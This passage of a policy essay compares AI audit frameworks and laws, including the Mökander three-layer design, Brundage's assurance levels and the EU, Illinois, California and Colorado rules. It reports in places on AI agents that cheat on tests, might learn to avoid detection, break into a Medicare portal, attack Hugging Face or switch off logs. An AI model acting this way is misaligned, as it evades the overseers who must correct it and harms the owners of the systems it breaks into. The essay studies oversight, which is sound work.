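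METR's June report gives another reason to look inside. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had detected the behaviour and reported it. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A model that behaves well and a model that hides its misbehaviour can produce the same test results. METR wrote that auditors could not settle the matter with traditional pre-release tests and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

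Events after the report also showed the risk of relying on information from the developer. METR had counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal AI use as a good sign. But a week before METR published, an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal, and OpenAI did not find out until August. An auditor inside the company might also have missed the break-in, but could have checked which agents the monitors covered.

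*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents that employees have. It proposes that developers start with three areas: how they monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. The evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and have a clear way to escalate urgent problems.

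Two developers began something similar in autumn 2026. Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch. At OpenAI, six people from Apollo are to spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to examine training, tests and internal use, and to assess whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts.

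The terms of publication matter as much as the access. For the June evaluation, METR signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports. It can still ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

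An embedded team can find out whether a developer follows its own rules and how it responded when something went wrong. It can't predict how a future model will behave, and it may not get through everything it is allowed to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. In his experience of large security audits, a small team finds real problems in the areas it reaches, and readers then wrongly assume the rest is safe. Evaluators can partly address this by publishing what they did not examine. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

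## Can one audit framework cover both?

One framework could cover both concerns if it set common rules for all auditors and left the testing to different specialists. The two fullest proposals each do part of this. In 2023 Mökander and colleagues designed a three-layered approach that covers discrimination and privacy in some detail but barely covers losing control of an AI system. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, contains careful plans for finding dangerous systems inside a company but very little about discrimination.

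### Three layers of audits

Mökander and colleagues propose separate audits of the company that develops a language model, the model itself, and the products people build on it. They combine methods from IT audits, computer model testing, and consumer product certification.

| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The developer | The model, after its initial training and before release | A product built on the model |
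| Main questions | Are the company's quality controls adequate? Do its records show how it built the model? Who answers for failures? | What can the model do, and where does it fail? | Is the product's purpose lawful, and does it suit the model? How does the product affect people? |
| Access | Staff, documents, premises and training data | The model and its training data, but not the company's internal processes | Often just inputs, outputs and public information |
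| Main readers | The developer's management, with selected evidence for regulators and for companies that use the model | The developer and companies that use the model | The public, at least in summary |

The layers depend on findings passing between them. Suppose a model auditor finds that the model judges CVs less reliably when applicants write them in a second language. Her report should reach the auditor of the employer's hiring tool, who checks whether the employer allowed for this weakness, perhaps by having a recruiter read those CVs. Once the tool is in use, its logs record how such applicants fared, and the developer can use the logs to retrain the model and correct its documentation. The governance auditor checks that the developer has a process for doing this.

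Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for all developers of large language models, but use application audits more selectively. This is a problem for job applicants, because application audits are the scheme's main check for discrimination. A developer could pass both compulsory audits without anyone examining an employer's rankings of applicants.

The design follows from seven claims about auditing language models:

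1. Checking compliance alone is unlikely to give adequate assurance.
2. The auditors must come from outside the developer.
3. The developer must actively cooperate with them.
4. Audits must cover the organisation as well as the technology.
5. Auditors need to change their technical methods considerably, because they developed them for systems with a single purpose.
6. Audits of the model itself will be important, because developers know little about its later uses.
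7. Some auditing must continue after release.

None of these claims is specific to near-term harms. An auditor of the coding agent also needs independence, the developer's help and a way to follow changes over time. But independence and collaboration conflict, since an auditor who helps a developer improve its safeguards may later have to judge her own advice. Mökander and colleagues accept that people can reasonably question how independent such collaborative audits are.

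The three-layer approach is based on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, AI developers and policymakers. This is a sound way to design an audit, but it doesn't show how well the layers would work together in a real company.

### Where loss of control could fit

The list of six risks that Mökander and colleagues took from a 2021 paper by Weidinger and colleagues leaves out loss of control. So do the four characteristics that they suggest a model auditor should examine:

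- Performance: how well the model does on a wide range of tasks.
- Robustness: how it copes with unusual or hostile inputs.
- Information security: how hard it is to extract training data, such as people's names and social security numbers, from the model.
- Truthfulness: how often it produces falsehoods, and how bad the worst ones are. One test they mention has 817 questions on 38 subjects, including healthcare and politics.

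The coding agent could do well on all four characteristics, being skilled, hard to confuse, unlikely to leak its training data and accurate about healthcare, and still exceed its permissions by switching off a log. A 2024 chapter by Mökander and colleagues, which extends the approach to generative AI, keeps three of the characteristics, leaves out truthfulness and adds nothing about control.

Mökander and colleagues offered the characteristics only as examples, though, so an auditor could add whether the model stays within the limits its operators set. They recommend choosing characteristics that relate to a social or ethical risk, carry over predictably from the model to its applications, and can be measured with existing tools. Staying within limits clearly relates to a serious risk, but it is less clear that the result would carry over, because an agent's behaviour depends on its passwords,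 tools and instructions, which vary between uses. It is also difficult to measure if the model can detect tests.

Auditing for discrimination raises a similar problem. What counts as unjust discrimination depends on the context and the country, so Mökander and colleagues think an auditor can say little about it from the model alone, and they assign it mainly to application audits. An auditor therefore has to study both biased rankings, a near-term harm, and breaches of permission, a control problem, in the setting where the model is used.

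The coding agent is used inside the developer's own offices, where the three-layered approach is weakest. Application audits are for products that other companies build, and model audits come before a release that might never happen, so only the governance audit remains. Mökander and colleagues argue in one sentence that full access is especially important for AI safety, because governance auditors should also evaluate the safeguards around "high-risk projects that providers may prefer not to discuss publicly". A coding agent with passwords to the company's servers could well be such a project, and an auditor with this mandate could review its permissions and monitoring.

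The sentence is a useful opening, but Mökander and colleagues don't define a high-risk project or explain how an auditor would find out about one the company had not mentioned. The 2024 chapter repeats the remark without the reference to AI safety.

Their plans for monitoring products after release could help too. They suggest automatic programs that alert someone, or intervene, when a system's outputs go beyond set limits. A company could use such a program to catch abusive replies from a chatbot, or a similar one to stop a coding agent from opening a forbidden connection. Extending application audits to a developer's internal products would therefore be a modest change to the design.

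### Auditing the whole developer

Brundage and colleagues start with the company, because they think an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the danger the company poses. They want auditors to examine four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud, or sexual images of people who did not consent.
- Unintended system behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes critical files.
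- Information security, including the theft of models or customers' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or help with self-harm.

Loss of control falls under the category of unintended system behaviour. A footnote distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people become unable to monitor or correct a system, from active loss of control, in which the system resists their oversight.

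To explain why they focus on the company, Brundage and colleagues describe four ways a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the whole. All four could affect an audit of the coding agent:

- The auditor tests the version on sale, while staff use a riskier version with more permissions.
- After the audit, an engineer gives the agent a new tool or relaxes a filter, so the finding no longer applies.
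- The model refuses a harmful request in a chat, but carries it out when other software divides the work into many steps.
- The public service is secure, but the servers that store the model are not, so a thief can copy the model and run it without its filters.

To avoid these mistakes, the auditor examines the company's models and systems, its governance and its computing hardware. Hardware is an important addition to the three-layered approach. If the auditor can account for how the company uses its computing power, she may discover a large training run or an internal system that nobody told her about. This would partly solve the problem of unknown high-risk projects, but the accounting is technically hard. In a less thorough audit, she would probably have to trust the company's own figures.

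### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence a sceptical outsider can have in the conclusion. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Tests of one system, with some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible |
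| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Several systems, internal records, past incidents and staff interviews | Problems outside the areas she sampled, long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. All of the company's activities, with constant monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors | Several million dollars a year | Not feasible yet, possibly early 2027 |
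| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Not feasible yet, possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-4 takes its standard from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. The paper describes the costs as very uncertain, and its dates for the upper levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

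Audits at different levels could have found different things before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. An AAL-1 auditor examining a model on sale might have noticed a tendency to cheat, as METR did in June. She would probably not have seen the notes that OpenAI's agents exchanged during training in May or the security alert of 27 June. An AAL-2 auditor would have received information about earlier incidents and interviewed security staff, so she would have had a fair chance of learning about both. But she could still have sampled the wrong records or accepted the explanation that stopping the tests was unnecessary.

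Apollo's planned work inside OpenAI is close to AAL-2 in length, and perhaps in depth, but it focuses on one question. An AAL-2 audit can also be narrow. The level shows how thoroughly the auditor examined the chosen subject, so readers have to look elsewhere in the report for what the audit left out.

### How the company audit treats discrimination

Brundage and colleagues cover several harms to people's rights, including leaks of private data, sexual images made without consent, and encouragement of self-harm. But they don't mention discrimination when they set out their four risk categories. Their glossary gives biased outputs as an example of unintended behaviour serious enough to risk large-scale harm. An auditor could argue that a model that ranks millions of applicants meets this condition, but she would have to make the argument herself.

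Even if the auditor succeeded, she might have few standards to judge the model by. In this scheme, auditors check a developer's claims and compare its practices with its policies, relevant regulations and industry best practice. If the developer had never claimed that its model was fair to job applicants, and hiring laws applied only to the employer, she could note the risk but might find no rule that the developer had broken.

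Another difficulty is that the scheme covers only frontier AI, so a simple program that only screens CVs would never qualify. The model in the employer's hiring tool might qualify at first but fall too far behind newer models after a year or two, while the employer was still using it. An older model is less likely than a newer one to have the most dangerous abilities, but ageing doesn't make it any fairer.

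Brundage and colleagues also compared their categories with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The categories covered every entry except those that didn't involve frontier AI or very significant harm. This is reasonable support for using the list as a guide to severe, visible failures, but weaker support for leaving out discrimination, which can go unnoticed and therefore unreported.

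The proposal is therefore incomplete as a joint framework, but Brundage and colleagues did not intend it to cover everything. They list layered approaches like the one from 2023 among the work they built on, so the two proposals could be combined. The company audit would replace a less thorough governance layer, and application audits would cover the employer.

### What four different audits would need

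The table compares the evidence an auditor would need for four harms. The first two are near-term, and the other two are usually matters of safety and control.

| | Biased ranking | Self-harm advice | Cyber misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Real hiring decisions by group, and CVs that differ only in the name | Many test conversations, judged by clinicians, and records of real complaints | Hacking tasks, attempts to get past the safeguards, and records of misuse | Tests of the agent's behaviour, attacks on its sandbox, and records of permissions and incidents |
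| Access | The employer's data, and the model's inputs and outputs | The chatbot as users see it, its filters, and some real conversations with names removed | Versions with and without safeguards | Internal versions, training records, logs and staff |
| Timing | Before use, then at regular intervals | Before release, after each major update, and during use | Before release or internal use, and after changes to the model or its safeguards | From training onwards, whether or not the company releases the model |
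| Standard | An impact ratio, plus discrimination law | Clinicians' agreed definition of a dangerous reply | An ability threshold, often set by the developer | No agreed measure, so mostly the developer's policies and safety case |
| Expertise | Statistics, recruitment and employment law | Mental health, child safety and the testing of language models | Computer security | AI behaviour, computer security and safety engineering |

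Biased ranking and loss of control have the least in common. The employer holds most of the evidence about the rankings, while the developer holds most of the evidence about the coding agent.

Audits for self-harm advice and for cyber misuse are similar, although people usually class the first as a near-term harm and the second as a safety problem. In both, the auditor sends a model large numbers of prompts, tries to get past its filters, and has specialists judge the replies. The auditor could use the same testing software and sampling methods for both, but would need clinicians to judge self-harm advice and hackers to judge cyber misuse. The division between near-term harms and safety is therefore a poor guide to which audits can share a framework.

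### Arguments for one framework

The best practical reason for a single framework is that audits for near-term harms and for long-term safety often need the same things from a developer. Training records could help one auditor explain why a model ranks certain CVs higher and help another discover whether it learned from examples of cheating. Negotiating secure access is slow, so it makes sense to do it once. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, which would discourage secrecy about either concern.

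The saving is smaller for audits that need little access. Mökander and colleagues consider inputs, outputs and public information enough for many application audits. Requiring the auditor of a hiring tool to pass the same background checks as someone handling a frontier model's weights would make the audit slower and more expensive with no benefit to applicants. A joint framework should base each auditor's level of access on the question the audit has to answer.

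Rules on auditor independence make as much sense for a hiring audit as for a sandbox test. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor own no shares in the company, receive pay that does not depend on the result, and wait before moving between the auditing firm and the company. They would allow some exceptions because few people understand frontier AI. For instance, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task. A framework covering both kinds of audit should limit such exceptions to subjects where experts are scarce.

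Another rule would require auditors to record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. This would stop an employer from leaving out three months of data after learning that they worsened its impact ratio, and a developer from quietly dropping a test in which its agent escaped.

Regulators could also check both kinds of audit in the same way. Brundage and colleagues suggest having another auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The New York State Comptroller's staff did something similar when they rechecked the city's review of bias audits and found potential problems the city had missed. Nobody has shown that rechecking works as well for frontier AI, but the reason for it is the same, since a signed report doesn't prove that the auditor did good work.

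A shared system for reporting incidents could reveal common causes. Suppose a developer relaxes a filter, and its chatbot starts giving worse advice to people in distress and more help to hackers. Separate databases might record these as unrelated problems. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker that would show each frontier developer's incident reports, policies and latest audit conclusions. Incident reporting would be less useful for discrimination, which rarely shows up as a single incident, so a framework would also have to require regular figures on outcomes.

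Joint audits could also reveal when a fix for one problem causes another. Mökander and colleagues warn that training a model to avoid toxic language may suppress writing by or about marginalised groups. A safety auditor who recommended a stricter filter might never notice this, but a colleague studying discrimination probably would. Similarly, a company might store more conversations to detect hackers, and a privacy specialist could ask how long it needs to keep them.

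### Arguments for separate frameworks

Critics of a joint framework can reply that few auditors understand both employment law and the behaviour of AI agents. Mökander and colleagues accept this and don't expect one organisation to carry out all three layers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. This fills the gap in skills, but the lead auditor still decides which questions get the most time, and she may favour the ones she understands.

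Brundage and colleagues suggest special certificates for auditors in capability evaluation, alignment, control, information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity, but none in discrimination or mental health. The list is only a suggestion, and an accrediting body could easily add to it. If nobody did, a joint framework could include discrimination in its scope but certify almost no one to examine it.

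Breadth can also make an audit shallow. With 30 risks to cover in six weeks, an auditor may confirm that the developer has a policy on each one without testing whether staff follow it. Brundage and colleagues warn repeatedly about audits turning into box-ticking, and note that companies can learn to satisfy a measure without reducing the risk behind it. Narrow audits have this problem too, as New York's experience with hiring tools showed. But with a broad audit, readers may also assume that a pass means every risk on the list was checked equally well.

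One remedy is to report the assurance level for each subject separately. For example, an auditor could give AAL-2 assurance about the coding agent's permissions, AAL-1 assurance about the model's ability to help hackers, and no assurance about the employer's rankings because she did not examine them. This is less convenient than one grade for the company, but a customer would know which risks still needed checking.

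The lack of a common measure is harder to deal with. No formula converts an impact ratio of 0.75 and a 1 per cent chance that an agent exceeds its permissions into one score. Any weights would depend on a judgement about which harm matters more, so people who disagree about priorities would also disagree about the weights.

Assurance levels don't provide such a measure, because they describe confidence, not harm. Two audits could both reach AAL-2 even if one found severe problems and the other found none. The levels also suit some evidence badly. An auditor who swaps the names on CVs can find strong evidence of bias with only ordinary access, but her work would count as AAL-1 at most under the criteria for access and time. Brundage and colleagues tie higher levels to deeper access largely because they want to rule out deception by the developer, whereas the main doubts about a bias audit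 are often about other things, such as whether the employer's data are complete.

A joint framework can work without a single score. Doctors test the heart and lungs differently and don't average the results, but they all follow the same rules on qualifications and records. AI auditors could share rules on access, independence and report format while keeping separate standards for each harm. Mökander and colleagues warn that too many overlapping audits blur responsibilities and use up scarce resources.

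This arrangement would depend on auditors sharing what they find. If the developer's auditor learns that the model undervalues CVs with career breaks, the employer's auditor needs to know, but the full report would normally go only to the developer's management and perhaps a regulator. Brundage and colleagues would publish a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, which might omit a weakness that matters to only one kind of customer. Mökander and colleagues would give selected evidence to the companies that build on a model, but they admit that their approach works only if people at every level want it to work or have incentives to make it work. A developer that fears losing customers has an incentive not to disclose the weakness, so a contract or law would probably have to require it to do so.

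## What do current laws require auditors to examine?

Most current laws deal with either near-term harms or catastrophic risks, and few require an independent audit. In the European Union, companies that sell hiring tools will have to check them for bias, usually without an outside auditor. The EU also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess dangers such as loss of control. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, but only for catastrophic risks. Colorado planned to require companies to guard against discrimination by algorithms, but dropped that requirement in 2026 before it took effect.

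### High-risk uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies some uses of AI as high-risk. These include uses in hiring, education, credit and policing, and safety functions in products such as machinery. Before a company sells a high-risk system, it must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

The EU AI Act's requirements for hiring tools cover both discrimination and human control. The maker must check the tool's data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also keep technical documentation, make the tool log events automatically, and design it so that a person can oversee it and override or stop it. The European expert group's voluntary guidelines had recommended much the same. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio, so a ratio of 0.75 doesn't by itself determine whether a tool complies.

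Under the EU AI Act, the company assesses itself in most cases. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including employment, the company checks its own quality controls and documents and then signs a declaration. In the eighth, biometrics such as face recognition, an outside organisation called a notified body must do the assessment, unless the company has fully applied official technical standards and chooses to assess itself. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve an outside body.

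Self-assessment is practical because few outside bodies have staff who could examine thousands of AI products, and because national authorities can demand the documents later and impose fines. But makers have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products, and the maker of a hiring tool doesn't have data on the employer's actual hiring decisions. The Act requires the employer to monitor the tool and keep its logs, but not to compare selection rates between groups. Some users, mainly public bodies, must also assess an AI system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they use it, but most private employers don't have to.

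These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses. A month earlier, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, National Law Review reported. Until December 2027, employers in the EU must still obey discrimination and data protection law, but nobody has to complete a conformity assessment for their hiring tools.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

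The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the abilities of these models and can spread widely through the products built on them, significantly affecting public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

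These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when, according to The Next Web, it gained the power to inspect models. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and impose fines. The rules on hiring tools will not apply until 16 months after the rules on dangerous models became enforceable.

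The EU AI Act doesn't require an outsider to test the model. That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. It gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign have to show it another way.

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

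- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Loss of control.
- Help with cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour against their interests.

Signatories must test the model for these risks themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is realistic in a field with few experts, but it gives developers little reason to help increase the supply of evaluators.

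### How discrimination left the Code's main list

In November 2024, the first draft of the Code listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. It was still on the list in the second draft a month later, but in the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters moved it to a separate list of risks that developers could choose to consider.

Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to the Commission to object that the drafters were making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. They argued that this narrowed a law legislators had already agreed on. Digital rights groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, made similar objections.

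The Act's wording supports arguments both for and against counting discrimination as a systemic risk. A systemic risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most capable models, and even a very simple program can discriminate between job applicants, whereas loss of control requires a capable model. But the Act's introductory notes, which guide its interpretation but aren't binding, mention harmful bias and discrimination as a source of systemic risk. There is also good reason to count discrimination, because if hundreds of employers build hiring tools on one model, its bias could lead all of them to reject the same people. A flaw in one employer's own software couldn't do that.

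The final text is a partial compromise. Discrimination isn't one of the four named risks, but the Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Developers therefore have to consider discrimination, but they make the first judgement about whether it is a systemic risk of their model. If a developer concludes that it is not, the Code doesn't require further tests for it, though the Commission could challenge that conclusion.

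### Yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for a broad independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The requirement applies to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties, including the duty to assess the risks from its service and algorithms. This assessment must cover illegal content, fundamental rights such as non-discrimination and privacy, elections and public security, and effects on children and on mental health. An auditor of a video platform, for example, would check whether the company had properly examined what its recommendation algorithm shows teenagers.

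The auditor can't have sold the platform other related services in the previous year. Her opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the platform has a month to report how it will follow her recommendations or justify not following them. New York City's law on hiring tools doesn't require a response to the audit.

The Digital Services Act shows that one audit can cover discrimination, privacy and mental health. But the Act applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a very large platform or search engine, or is part of one. Its list of risks also doesn't include losing control of an AI agent.

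### Illinois

Three US states regulate frontier AI developers. Only Illinois requires independent audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes this duty on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group earns more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

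A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- Giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
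- Evading the control of its developer or user.

Discrimination doesn't meet this definition at any scale, so an auditor would have no duty to mention that a model had unfairly rejected a million job applicants. Advice that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations would probably not count either, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. The Act leaves in place other laws that may apply to both cases.

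The coding agent from the earlier example fits the law much better. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An auditor could therefore ask who approved the agent's passwords and whether the monitors worked. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

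The Act requires a compliance audit, in which the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. But the developer writes the framework and chooses its thresholds, so a company with modest standards could pass by following them. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test models independently or look for risks that the framework missed.

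The rules on independence and access are fairly strong. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. How much auditors can examine will depend largely on whether "reasonably necessary" covers staff interviews, logs and access to the models, none of which the Act mentions by name.

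The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as it safely can. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The higher figure is 0.6 per cent of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the duty applies, so bad publicity may be a stronger incentive to comply.

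The threshold for reporting an incident is also high. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported either in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The Act also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, not a deception test, so lawyers could argue about whether the attack would qualify. An auditor could still examine the attack when reviewing how the company managed its internal models.

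MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 date gives people time to build auditing expertise. The Act calls for experience with experts in the safety of frontier models but not for knowledge of discrimination or mental health, which is consistent with its scope.

### New York and California

New York nearly required audits too. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally included outside auditors, which a policy working group in California had also recommended, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed a yearly independent audit among the act's duties. But the governor had negotiated changes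 with lawmakers and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not require audits. It defines catastrophic risk as the Illinois law does. Large developers must describe in detail how they use third parties to assess such risks, and state how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. These disclosures could embarrass a developer that uses no outside evaluators, but the Act doesn't oblige it to hire any. California's law on frontier developers also relies on published frameworks rather than independent audits.

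California took a different approach in September 2026, when its governor signed two bills on the same day, and began to regulate auditors before requiring any audits. Senate Bill 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven skill in assessing the risks of AI systems. The law expressly makes hiring one voluntary. A company might still do so because a court can consider the audit if someone sues over harm from the system, though the audit won't settle the case.

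The second law, Assembly Bill 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors can't audit their own work, look for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone who worked on the same subject there in the past year. They must report what they did not assess and where they had too little access. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

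Of these laws, Assembly Bill 1405 comes closest to setting common rules for both kinds of audit. State law includes both discrimination law and the rules for frontier developers, so the same standards of independence would apply to auditors of hiring tools and auditors of coding agents. An audit team must together have the expertise the subject requires, which leaves room for different specialists. But the bill's definition probably excludes an open-ended risk audit if no state law requires the controls the auditor checks.

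Senate Bill 813 also covers AI risks in general, but its process for drafting criteria favours AI companies and safety experts. The agency must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, while it consults consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate". The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents the law as a response to powerful AI that poses "real threats to humanity". The agency could still write good criteria for bias auditors, but the law doesn't require the working groups to include an expert on bias.

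An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding standards for safety, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law does not include the commission.

Under the laws already passed, compulsory audits of frontier developers begin in Illinois in 2028, and California's register opens a year later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". That prediction may prove true of new bills.

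### Colorado and the White House accord

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the systems' impact every year. Lawmakers had been trying to revise it ever since, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. The new law removes the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the yearly assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

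The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires an employer to tell applicants that it uses AI in the hiring decision. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the AI's role. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The law covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so it would probably apply to an employer that gives the tool and a recruiter equal weight, whereas New York City's law might not.

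These rights can help an applicant whose CV the tool misread, but they won't reveal a pattern across applicants. The law doesn't require developers or employers to carry out an audit. Employers must keep records for three years, but only those they need to show compliance. The law gives software versions and changes as examples, but not selection rates by sex or ethnicity. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

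At the federal level, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal standard instead of its own law only if that standard also requires equivalent independent audits, so a voluntary accord would not be enough.

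### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is examined | Which harms | Who examines | Binding? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Companies that make or sell the systems | Discrimination, unsafe operation, lack of human oversight | Usually the company itself, sometimes a notified body | Yes | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | The developer, outside evaluators under the Code, and the Commission | The Act is, the Code is voluntary | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
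| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines | Illegal content and harms to rights, elections, children and health | An independent auditor, yearly | Yes | 2023 for the first platforms |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | An independent auditor, yearly | Yes | 1 January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | No auditor required | Yes, for disclosure | 1 January 2027 |
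| California SB 813 | Companies that volunteer | AI risks in general | Auditors the state has approved | No duty to have an audit | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The auditors themselves | Any harm that state law makes companies control | The state, if someone reports misconduct | Yes, for auditors | 1 January 2029 |
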